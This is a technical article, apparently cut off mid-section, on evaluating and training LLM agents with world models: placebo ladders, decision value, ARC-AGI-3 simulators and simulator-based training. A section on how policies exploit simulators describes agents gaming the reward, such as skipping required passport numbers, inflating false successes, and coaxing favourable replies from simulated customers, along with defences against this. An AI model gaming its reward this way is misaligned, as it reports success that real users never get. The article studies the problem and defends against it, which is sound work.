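Testing several placebos, each with slightly more content than the last, can show where a gain comes from. Suppose the order has gone through without a visible confirmation and the agent is considering clicking "Continue" again.

| Condition | Note the evaluator reads about the click | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| No note | None | The evaluator's own judgement |
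| Length-matched text | "This is one of several possible actions." | Whether extra words alone matter |
| Stated intent | "This would complete the purchase." | Whether describing the action helps |
| Recalled history | "Last time, this button reloaded the page." | Whether a reminder helps |
| Shuffled prediction | "A list of bookings opens." (the prediction for "My bookings") | Whether the prediction has to match the action |
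| Model's prediction | "A confirmation of a second purchase appears." | What the world model contributes |
| True outcome | The page that really appears | What a perfect one-step prediction would contribute |

A language model has to write the stated intent, so this condition also controls for most of the computation used to make a prediction. The true outcome is worth testing early, because if it doesn't improve the agent's choices, better predictions probably won't either.

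Shuffled predictions can do harm, because an evaluator that believes them will make worse choices than one with no notes. The gap between real and shuffled predictions then includes that harm. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) checks for this in an experiment where agents working on retail tasks received planning guidance, a shuffled version of it, or minimal instructions. The real guidance raised success by 7.17 percentage points over the shuffled version, in 265 matched comparisons on 23 tasks. The shuffled version did no worse on average than minimal instructions, so harm from false information doesn't explain the gain.

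### Self-simulation at a single decision

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested the whole ladder on ALFWorld's household chores. Each of the three open models wrote the predictions and also acted as the evaluator that read them, which Chen and Chen call self-simulation.

Games were stopped at 1,590 different moments, and the evaluator chose from four actions each time. One of the four was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a place the agent had already left. A planning program with access to the location of everything in the game calculated the shortest way to finish after each action, which identified the best action exactly. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

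| Note | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.8, 27 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Length-matched text | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Stated intent | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Recalled history | 64.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Shuffled predictions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Model's own predictions | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| True outcomes | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

Giving evaluators the true outcomes raised their scores by 8 to 11 points, while giving them the models' own predictions made no detectable difference. Shuffled predictions lowered their scores by 5 to 8 points, so the evaluators were using the predictions they were given. The models' predictions must therefore have contained no useful information that the evaluators didn't already have.

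The most important factor was whether an action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was already standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Llama predicted that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD. On a scale from 1 to 9, it rated this useless move 7.47, above its earlier rating of 7.34 for taking the CD. When Llama received the game's real response, "Nothing happens", its rating of the move fell to 5.04.

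Qwen and Gemma predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, but they rarely chose those actions anyway. They also tended to predict failure correctly where the prediction was least needed, doing so in more than 80% of cases where the evaluator had already ranked the impossible action last, compared with 62% of the others.

Predictions from Qwen, which had more knowledge than Llama, did raise Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, almost half of the gain from true outcomes. Qwen's predictions didn't help Gemma, and Llama's made both larger models worse. A separate world model could also supply knowledge the policy lacks if it were trained on recordings the policy was not trained on, but Chen and Chen did not test such a model.

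The 8 to 11 points also overstate what a good world model could add. True outcomes helped most, by 18 to 21 points, when the best action was to look somewhere new, because they revealed what was in the cupboard, which no model can reliably predict from the history. When Chen and Chen removed newly visible objects from the true outcomes, the gain was 7.2 points for Llama and about 2.5 for the other two models. A world model that applied the rules perfectly and predicted the contents of cupboards sensibly would probably add more than this, but less than the full 8 to 11 points.

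### Self-simulation over whole episodes

The same predictions looked much better when the agent played complete games. Chen and Chen ran the two larger models on 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, with a limit of 40 steps. At each step the agent sampled eight actions, kept the four most common distinct ones, and took the one its evaluator rated highest, a method called reranking. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

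| Condition | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's most likely action, no reranking | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Reranking, no note | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Stated intent | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Recalled history | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Shuffled predictions | 76.1 | not tested |
| Model's own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True outcomes | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate by 9 points over reranking without notes, about as much as true outcomes did. But in two-thirds of the cases where Qwen followed a prediction that the target was in a new place, the target wasn't there.

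Chen and Chen argue that the predictions help by restating what the agent already knows when it needs it. After many steps, an evaluator that reads only "go to shelf 3" has to search a long history to find out what was on shelf 3, but a prediction repeats that information. With predictions, the share of Qwen's moves that returned to a place it had already visited fell from 39% to 32%, and the average game length fell from 17.3 steps to 13.7. Recalled observations, which contain no predictions, provided two-thirds of the gain.

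In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched twelve shelves, two cabinets and the safe, then searched all the shelves again and failed. With predictions, it tried more likely places, found the watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

The explanation fits these results, but others could too. Every prompt contained at most the last ten steps, so when Qwen returned to the first shelves, its prompt no longer included its earlier search of them. If the recalled notes drew on the whole game, they gave the evaluator information it otherwise lacked. A longer history in the prompt might have had the same effect.

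Qwen's predictions were also weakly informative about where objects tend to be. When Qwen looked in a place where it had predicted the target would be, it found the target 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without notes. Their overall effect seems small, since the target turned up on 19% of all first visits with predictions.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because half of the 1,590 single decisions came from about the first three steps of a game, when there was little to remember. Repeating the single-decision test at step 20 would show more directly whether reminders produce the gain.

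The measured gain from lookahead depends heavily on the baseline. Qwen solved 100 games without reranking and 121 with its own predictions. Of the 21 extra games, nine came from reranking, seven from adding notes that stated the intent, and five from replacing those intents with predictions. Gemma lost nine games through reranking because its evaluator ranked worse actions above the ones it would have taken anyway. Stated intents recovered four of those games and predictions another four, leaving Gemma one game below the plain agent. Gemma's lookahead therefore shows a gain of eight games, or six points, when compared with reranking alone, but no gain when compared with the plain agent.

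The five games for Qwen and four for Gemma are the closest available estimates of $\Delta$, but either could be due to chance. Chen and Chen also did not use the length-matched text control in the full games, though stated intent is the stricter control.

### Decision value

A prediction can also look useful just because the evaluator is poor. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang and colleagues therefore measure what predictions add to an evaluator that has already learned to judge actions well. They call this decision value:

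$$\text{DV}_M(W \mid E_\theta) = M(E_\psi; W) - M(E_\theta).$$

Here $W$ is the world model and $M$ is any measure of how good the choices are, such as task success. The direct evaluator $E_\theta$ takes the task, the current screen and a candidate action as input. $E_\psi$ is trained the same way but also receives the screen that $W$ predicts. The same world model can have a high decision value for a weak evaluator and none for a strong one.

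Their experiments with prompted evaluators show why the training has to match. On the 3,000 recorded phone steps, lookahead raised the share of actions matching the person's by 2.5 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it by 1.4 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The candidate actions and predicted screens were the same each time. Rewriting the same screens as plain text or accessibility trees cut Opus's gain to 1.2 points. All of these differences came from how the evaluator processed the predictions.

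The matched test compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score each candidate action by whether it matched what the person did. Both versions used the same training examples, but one also had the predicted screens. The measure was AUROC, here the chance that a matching action scores higher than a non-matching one. Adding the predictions changed AUROC by −0.0003 with one set of training candidates and +0.0005 with another, and both 95% intervals lay within ±0.004. By comparison, training the model to score candidates had raised AUROC from 0.775 to about 0.95.

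So the predicted screens added essentially nothing to this measure, but the measure has limits:

- With AUROC already near 0.95, there was not much room for improvement.
- The evaluators learned to agree with a person's recorded action, which the current screen may usually reveal without any thought about consequences.
- A small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in success. Leaving the probability estimates out of the evaluator's training, which cost 6.0 points of task success on AndroidWorld, lowered AUROC by only 0.023.

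The test also has no version that replaces Code2World's predictions with the true next screens, so it can't show whether the predictions were too inaccurate to help or whether even correct ones would have been useless. Running that version would require executing every candidate action, because a recording shows the result of only one.

Tang and colleagues then used the direct evaluator on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, running each task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

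| Agent proposing the actions | First choice | Lookahead, separate evaluator | Lookahead, agent as evaluator | Trained evaluator, no predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.1 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 46.6 |

The direct evaluator, which never saw a prediction, did best with all three agents and needs only one quick scoring step per candidate. Its smallest lead over lookahead was 4.3 points, with an interval from 0 to 8.6. However, it had training that the prompted lookahead evaluators lacked, so these figures are not decision values. Until someone tests the trained evaluator with predicted screens on AndroidWorld, the result mainly shows that a builder with recordings of people using apps may get more from training an evaluator than from adding a world model.

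On the 14 unfamiliar Korean apps, the direct evaluator's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on which agent proposed the actions. The agents' own confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84, and lookahead scored 0.58 to 0.69 with either Code2World or gWorld. Lookahead therefore seems to have degraded more on the new apps and language than the direct evaluator, which uses only the real screen.

Lookahead beat the direct evaluator in one comparison. On MiniWob, a collection of small web tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 28.5% of tasks alone, 32.0% with the direct evaluator and 38.9% with lookahead. With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the direct evaluator again did better, with 44.4% against 40.8% for lookahead. The direct evaluator had learned from recordings of ordinary websites, which look quite different from MiniWob tasks. Where no suitable recordings exist, lookahead may be the better choice for a weak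 agent.

### Executable models in unfamiliar games

A world model can influence more than the choice between a few candidates. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games, the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Coding agents often write a program that simulates the game, then use it to plan. The score compares the agent's action count on each level with a human baseline, and 100 means the agent completed every level in no more actions than the baseline.

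Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had built such an agent and wanted to know which parts mattered. He compared four versions:

1. **Textual:** the agent keeps a written description of the game's rules.
2. **Executable:** it also maintains a program that simulates the game, and a planner that uses it.
3. **Simplification:** it also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
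4. **Verification:** it also receives a fixed program structure and tools that replay past actions in the simulator and compare the resulting screens with the real ones, cell by cell.

Each version played the 25 public games once per setting. The last two rows come from a follow-up with a slightly updated system.

| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
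|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

Requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of four settings, by up to 7.7 points. The full package with verification always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, but used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the textual version. A stronger model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than any of the additions.

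The experiment measures the effect of requiring agents to maintain a program, which may be much smaller than the effect of having predictions at all. The textual agents could still run Python and write a temporary simulator whenever they wanted one, so the result doesn't show that world models are unimportant here. The verification version also changed several things together, so Rodionov can't attribute its lead to the replay checks alone.

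Still, Rodionov's textual agent, which is not required to write a program, is a valuable control for the scores of systems that are. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, which has a model write each game as a program, test the program against past observations and plan inside it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35 on the public games, while Rodionov's agent scored 95.97 with the same model. Schema also replayed games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Kepler, another system that uses an executable model, which scored 100 on every public game after being developed on those games. Neither Schema's score nor Kepler's shows that the executable model was necessary.

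Memory is a large confounder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling of GPT-5.6's scores to a harness (the software that passes observations to a model, stores its history and runs its tools) that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same kind of change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% on non-public games. An experimenter who added a world model and better memory together could easily credit the improvement to the wrong one.

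GPT-6 Astra also built a world model without being required to, recording objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. At these scores, adding a component to the best systems can't produce a measurable gain, so new comparisons will need weaker models, less reasoning or harder games. Smaller systems still have room for measurable gains. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 with an open model whose agents keep files of confirmed rules, and credits many complementary design choices rather than any one part.

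### How far these results reach

The ALFWorld and phone experiments mainly cover predictions of a single step. A longer rollout might reveal, for example, that a cheap fare excludes luggage. In a small test by Tang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's gain over the agent's first choice was 2.5 points with one predicted step, 1.8 with two and 1.9 with three. But the recorded phone tasks may contain few decisions that require looking further ahead.

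The environments are also limited to household chores, phone apps, small web tasks and puzzle games. Like the earlier tests of lookahead, these experiments don't count irreversible mistakes separately.

Chen and Chen used models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and ran each full game once. Larger models could change the result in either direction because they predict better but also need less help. On AndroidWorld, the direct evaluator's advantage over the agent's first choice shrank from 16.4 points with the weakest agent to 5.8 with the strongest.

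The Berkeley-led team's discriminative world model and Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld model seemed to help more, but neither experiment included an evaluator that had equal training and worked without predictions. Both world models learned from recorded interactions, so they may have supplied knowledge the agent lacked. Applying the decision-value formula to either system would test learned world models better than another self-simulation experiment would.

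### A protocol

A builder with an environment that can be reset could proceed as follows:

1. Save a few hundred states that the agent reached, from late in its tasks as well as early, and fix the candidate actions for each.
2. Execute every candidate from its saved state and record what really happens.
3. Have the same evaluator choose an action under each condition of the ladder. If true outcomes don't help, fix the evaluator or find harder decisions before improving the world model.
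4. Train two evaluators on the same examples, one with predictions and one without.
5. Run complete tasks with the plain agent, reranking without notes, the best placebo and the predictions. Choose the placebo from the results of step 3, so that the final tasks don't influence the choice.
6. Use the same tasks and starting conditions for every version, and count crashes as failures.

The builder should decide before running step 5 that the main result will be the difference between the predictions and the best placebo.

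Complete tasks are expensive because small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent episodes. For a rise from 50% to 55%, this is $7.85 \times 0.4975 / 0.0025$, or about 1,560 episodes per version.

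Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce this a lot. Many tasks are so easy that both versions succeed, or so hard that both fail, and only the tasks with different results say which version is better. If $\psi$ is the share of tasks with different results and $\delta$ is the difference in success rates, the number of paired tasks is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

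| Share of tasks with different results | Paired tasks needed to detect a rise from 50% to 55% |
|---|---|
| 50% (the results are unrelated) | 1,560 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 310 |

Chen and Chen's results show the benefit of matching games played with and without predictions. Qwen gained 9 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 14.2 points. This is consistent with the predictions turning about 13 losses into wins and only one win into a loss. Treating the two sets of 134 games as unrelated would have widened the interval to between 0.7 and 17.2 points.

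Few benchmarks have 310 tasks, so experimenters often repeat the ones they have. Repetition averages out luck within a task, but the effect may also differ from task to task, and only more tasks can average that out. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each per version, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2v/k}{n}},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true effect varies between tasks and $v$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose a benchmark has 116 tasks, $\tau$ is 10 percentage points and $v$ is 0.1. The standard error is 4.3 points with one run per task, 2.6 with three and 1.6 with ten. Detecting a 5-point effect takes a standard error of about 1.8, so three runs are too few and ten are enough. For the same reason, a bootstrap should resample whole tasks together with all their runs.

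### Measuring reliability

Repeated runs are also the only way to find out whether an agent is dependable. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80% of tasks and never the rest, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Both have the same mean, but the first completes 80% of tasks five times in a row and the second only 33%. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $m$ runs on task $i$, an unbiased estimate of the chance that $k$ runs all succeed is

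$$\binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k},$$

averaged over the tasks. A task with nine successes in ten runs scores 50% for $k = 5$. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts works, as Zhang and colleagues did for WorldEvolver, hides this kind of failure. A customer who ends up with two tickets doesn't benefit from the four attempts that would have gone well.

A single bad run can also decide a comparison. In one of Rodionov's games, the verification agent with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.76, while the textual and simplification versions scored 90.56 and 100. Had it scored 90, its average over the 25 games would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than its actual 2.3-point lead over the textual version. One run per game is too few to tell how often such low scores occur or whether verification makes them more likely.

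Averages can also hide consistent failures. On MiniWob, lookahead raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall success by 10 points, but success on tasks that involve dates fell from 85% to zero, and from 90% to zero with Qwen3-VL-235B. Booking flights requires choosing dates, so an agent with this failure would be useless for that purpose despite a better average. Results should therefore include success by type of task, the number of tasks that got worse, and the average for the worst tenth.

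Ordinary tasks produce too few harmful actions for a useful comparison. Showing that predictions cut unwanted purchases from 2% of episodes to 1% would take about 2,300 unpaired episodes per version. If the builder instead starts every episode one click away from an unwanted purchase, the rates might be 40% and 20%, and about 80 episodes per version would be enough.

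## Training the agent inside the learned model

A world model removes the risk and waiting involved in training an agent on a live website by generating the pages itself. The most direct way for an agent to learn not to buy a second plane ticket is to buy one and get a low reward, but nobody would allow this on a live airline site. Live sites are also slow, and many limit how often a visitor can load pages. Mao and colleagues trained a shopping agent on eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update, so 120 updates took 15,360 attempts. At fifteen clicks per attempt and three seconds per page, that would take eight days of continuous loading on a real site.

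The training loop has five steps:

1. Take a task and a real starting page from a recording.
2. Let the policy choose an action and the world model predict the next page, and repeat until the policy stops or the rollout reaches its limit.
3. Have a judge decide whether the attempt succeeded.
4. After several attempts at the same task, update the policy to favour the actions from attempts that scored above the group's average.
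5. Every so often, test the policy in the real environment.

In a simpler version, the builder collects successful simulated attempts once and fine-tunes the policy to imitate them.

### Web agents

Xiao and colleagues used the simpler version with WebWorld. To get varied tasks, they had a language model turn a specific request, such as one for a flight to London on a given date, into a vague one. An agent acted on the vague request in the simulator, and the language model wrote a new specific task to match what the agent had done. The agent then attempted that task, and they kept the 8,000 successful attempts. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the real WebArena sites from 9.8% to 20.7%, and Qwen3-14B's from 15.1% to 24.3%.

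They did not compare this with fine-tuning on 8,000 real trajectories. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models cites two such comparisons. An agent trained on simulated sessions from WebSynthesis matched one trained on a similar amount of real data, and *From Word to World* found the same with 1,000 simulated and 1,000 real trajectories.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a web agent inside a learned world model. The world model is GPT-oss-120b, an open model that they fine-tuned on recorded web sessions to describe what each action changes. The agent is NNetNav, which has 8 billion parameters and had already learned from the same collection of sessions. Simulated rollouts start from random points in the recordings and last at most five steps, and a language model judges whether each attempt completed the task. Ding and colleagues also replaced half of the simulated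 rollouts with real expert trajectories.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. WebVoyager uses live websites, and WebRL is an agent that learned from its own exploration of real sites.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting policy | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| WebRL | 26.7 | 32.6 |
| DynaWeb with GPT-oss-120b as simulator, prompted only | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| DynaWeb with the trained simulator | 31.0 | 38.7 (35.4 in the comparison of simulators) |

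The comparison with WebRL doesn't control for data or budget. The comparison between simulators is better controlled because only the simulator changed. On WebArena, training the simulator accounted for 10.1 of the 15.2 points gained, and on WebVoyager the untrained simulator gave no gain.

Agents trained only on simulated data tended to do worse than the policy they started from, but making about 40% of the data real expert trajectories was enough for a large improvement. The main results don't include an agent that received the same number of updates on expert trajectories alone, so they don't show how much the simulated half added.

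*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), which presents the DreamGym simulator, gives the clearest comparison of real-data budgets. It applies the same reinforcement-learning algorithms with three amounts of real interaction. The table averages success rates over three small agents and two algorithms.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
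| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| Simulator only | 0 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

Agents that practiced in the simulator and then took 5,000 real steps did at least as well as agents trained on 80,000 real steps in all three environments. The zero in the second row counts only the agent's own practice, since the simulator had been trained on recorded real sessions. WebArena-Lite is a weak test of training in the real environment because its sites are hard to reset between attempts. The paper's text gives a success rate there above 30% for agents trained only in the simulator, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%.

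### Tools, search, phones and code

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained agents in simulations of three kinds of work. For OpenClaw, the agent platform absent from the world model's training data, it expanded a small set of real sessions into 4,000 simulated environments. Training there raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general Qwen model was the simulator instead, the trained agent scored 66.7 and 47.8.

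The other experiments used control instructions, which tell the simulator how to respond, for example by returning an intermittent error or only part of a result. Tool Decathlon and MCPMark test how well agents use software tools, and WideSearch tests how well they collect facts from the web.

| Benchmark | Before | Simulated training, no control instructions | Simulated training, with control instructions | Training with a live search engine |
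|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 | not applicable |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 | not applicable |
| WideSearch | 34.0 | not tested | 50.3 | 45.6 |

For the tool tasks, the instructions also described the final state required for success, which the team took from sessions where stronger agents had solved the task in the real environment. The gain could therefore come from the harder conditions or from better information about correct responses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

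For search, the simulator generated fictional worlds, each built on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it is unlikely to mistake the invented facts for real ones later. The simulated search results were designed to leave out full answers, so the agent learned to open pages, and its page extractions per attempt rose from 2.5 to 4.0. Training with the live search engine reduced them to 1.5. Both agents trained for 60 steps, but on different tasks. The result suggests that practice designed to teach a skill can work better than ordinary practice on the real web, even if the simulator copies the web poorly.

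*WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on 2,000 tasks, with Code2World supplying every screen. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 22.4% to 39.8%. UI-R1, a separate agent also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 30.8%, or about ten fewer tasks, but the comparison doesn't control for training data. The WM-R1 agent can also query Code2World while it works, but giving the untrained agent lookahead with Code2World raised its success rate only to 28.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the training.

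There is less evidence for code agents. Qwen-AgentWorld can simulate terminals and software repositories, but the team reports no results for agents trained in those simulations. The closest evidence comes from parts of MCPMark, where success on tasks with PostgreSQL, a database program, rose from 28.6% to 47.6% (about four more tasks), while success on GitHub tasks stayed at 17.4%. Developers also have less reason to simulate code, because they can run it in a container and reset the container afterwards.

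### How a policy exploits the simulator

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real success rate and $J_M(\pi)$ its success rate inside the world model. Training raises

$$J_M(\pi) = J(\pi) + \big[J_M(\pi) - J(\pi)\big].$$

The policy can increase this sum by getting better at the task or by finding actions that the model wrongly rewards, and the training signal does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose some flights require a passport number and the airline's form rejects bookings without one. The world model's training data contained few rejected forms, so it usually predicts a confirmation page even when the number is missing. Looking up the number takes several clicks, and the agent sometimes gets lost on the way. Attempts that skip the number therefore score better in simulation, and training teaches the agent to skip it more often.

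The builder makes 100 simulated bookings early in training and 100 later, then replays all of them on a test copy of the site. Early on, 50 bookings succeed in the simulator. On replay, 45 of those succeed, and so do 3 that failed in the simulator. Later, 80 succeed in the simulator. On replay, only 38 of those succeed, and so do 2 that failed in the simulator. For simplicity, assume the agent succeeds as often when it acts directly on the test site as its bookings do on replay.

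| Measurement | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the simulator | 50% | 80% |
| Success on the real site | 48% | 40% |
| World model's one-step accuracy on old recordings | 97% | 97% |
| Consistency ratio | 48/48 = 1 | 40/40 = 1 |
| Simulated successes that also succeed on replay | 45 of 50 (90%) | 38 of 80 (48%) |

Both real success rates have fallen, yet the first row looks like excellent progress. One-step accuracy can't change, because neither the model nor the test set has changed. The consistency ratio doesn't show the problem either, because it compares the two falling rates with each other.

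Testing the agent on the real site shows the decline, but it takes many tasks. With 200 different tasks in each test, the uncertainty on the 8-point drop is almost 10 points either way. Replaying simulated successes is much more sensitive. If the builder replays 40 of them, about 36 should work early in training and 19 later, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The best-documented real case is from WebShop. Mao and colleagues took two versions of a policy trained only in the simulator, one after 30 updates and one after 75, and replayed 1,024 attempts by each on the same tasks. False successes rose from 37 to 131, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. Some of the rise may have occurred because the better-trained agent completed more purchases. Real success reached 56.5% after 150 updates, compared with 63.5% for a policy trained in the real shop, so it didn't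 collapse as in the booking example.

Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action, a weakness that a policy could exploit in the same way. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a related problem they call hallucination drift. As the agent reaches states that were not in the simulator's training data, the simulated responses become less and less like those of any real environment.

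Agents can also exploit simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to phrase questions so that a simulated customer gave favourable replies. Their training rewards kept rising, but they did worse when a different language model simulated the customer.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) provides similar evidence from the board game Diplomacy, without training the policy. An agent chose among candidate moves using a language model's predictions. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey mostly about robotics and control, adds that a policy trained on imagined experience can retain the model's biases after it stops using the model. For example, an agent that learned to skip passport numbers would keep skipping them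 on the real site.

### Defences and their costs

In Ding and colleagues' data, about 36% of actions opened a substantially different page, and the world model got about 12% of those pages completely wrong, or roughly 4% of all steps. If the errors are independent, about 20% of five-step rollouts contain at least one, compared with 48% of fifteen-step rollouts. Agents trained on rollouts of four or five steps did best. However, a five-step rollout from the start of a fifteen-click booking never reaches the payment. Starting rollouts from later real pages gives the policy practice at finishing, but it still can't learn that choosing a non-refundable fare at the third click caused a problem at the fifteenth.

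Mao and colleagues compared several ways of dividing practice between WebShop and its simulator. Three schedules that began with 30 updates in the real shop and then mixed the two reached 64.5%, 67.0% and 68.5%. Real practice alone reached 63.5%, and the three schedules used 40% fewer real attempts. A half-and-half mixture without the real start reached 61.0%. These are single runs tested on 200 tasks, so the three schedules' lead over real practice could be chance, but mixing seems to have done no harm. It still took 11,520 real attempts, which is easy to do in a test shop but unrealistic on an airline's live site.

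A check on whether the agent succeeded has to use information from outside the simulator, such as the test site's order records, because a second language model given the same false confirmation page will probably also classify the booking as successful. Mao and colleagues continued training one policy with simulated pages but took the rewards from the real shop. It reached 60.0% after 30 more updates, compared with 51.0% with simulated rewards. In both versions, the world model made its predictions from the real history, so this setup required a real shop running alongside the simulator.

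Checking only some attempts takes fewer resources. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a method called WMRL that executes some attempts for real at every training step and uses the results to rescale the simulated rewards. The paper's own system, which automates AI research, runs a few of the proposals that its simulator rates highest and adds the results to the simulator's records. False successes should be easiest to find among these highly rated proposals.

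Mao and colleagues had mixed results when they used a classifier to choose what to check instead of choosing at random. Training the classifier took up to 99,197 replayed actions, about three times as many as a whole training run with checks. In the one comparison they had planned in advance, on 500 reserved tasks, the classifier method reached 66.4% against 64.4% for random checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to start.

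**Pessimism.** The builder can subtract a penalty from the reward when the world model is uncertain:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u,$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO, a method for control tasks such as simulated robots, works this way. A large penalty also discourages the policy from trying anything new. And it helps only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong, for which there is little evidence in language models. If the model confidently predicts a confirmation page without a passport number, $u$ is small and the policy keeps nearly the full reward.

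Making the simulator more random doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. In LOGIGEN, agents trained with a more random simulated customer were more robust when another model took over the role. Randomness had a similar benefit for Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing controller. However, it also makes training noisier.

**Periodic real tests.** The builder should choose which version of the policy to keep by its success in the real environment, and reserve a separate set of tasks for measuring the final result. Training shouldn't stop at the first decline, because success can recover. In Mao and colleagues' simulator-only run, real success fell from 48.5% to 41.5% between updates 60 and 90, then rose to its best level by update 150. On a live airline site, these tests have to stop before payment, so the builder also needs a test copy of the checkout to find out whether the agent completes its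 bookings.

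## Updating the model and the agent together over many rounds

A world model that never changes becomes less accurate as the agent using it improves. Suppose the first version of a booking agent usually gets stuck on the passenger form. Its sessions contain few seat maps or payment pages, so a world model trained on those sessions might make errors on 1% of pages up to the form and 20% of later pages. While only 2% of the agent's steps reach later pages, the overall error rate is 1.4%, and if errors are independent, 81% of fifteen-step rollouts have none. Once the agent learns to get past the form, 30% of its steps may be on later pages. The error rate is then 6.7%, and only 35% of rollouts have no errors.

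*ObsSpec* (2026) measured how a world model becomes outdated as the policy changes, using a system that predicts tool outputs so that the agent can continue before the real ones arrive. It compared a world model that kept learning alongside the policy with one frozen after the policy's 100th training step. The frozen model was 4.8 percentage points less accurate at step 200 and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500. Part of this gap may come from the other model's extra training rather than from changes in the policy.

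*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* provides a cleaner test. Its system, LM2LM, trains one language model, the proposer, to suggest better ways of training small language models. The world model, GPT-6 Sol, reads records of real experiments and predicts how much each suggestion would help. With a fixed set of 100 records, it ranked pairs of suggestions correctly 72% of the time early in the proposer's training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the proposer had learned to make many suggestions that the world model overrated.

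In another version, the world model received new records during training. When it ranked that version's final suggestions, it was right 44% of the time with the original records and 61% with the updated ones. The suggestions and the model's weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the updated records.

### What can change between rounds

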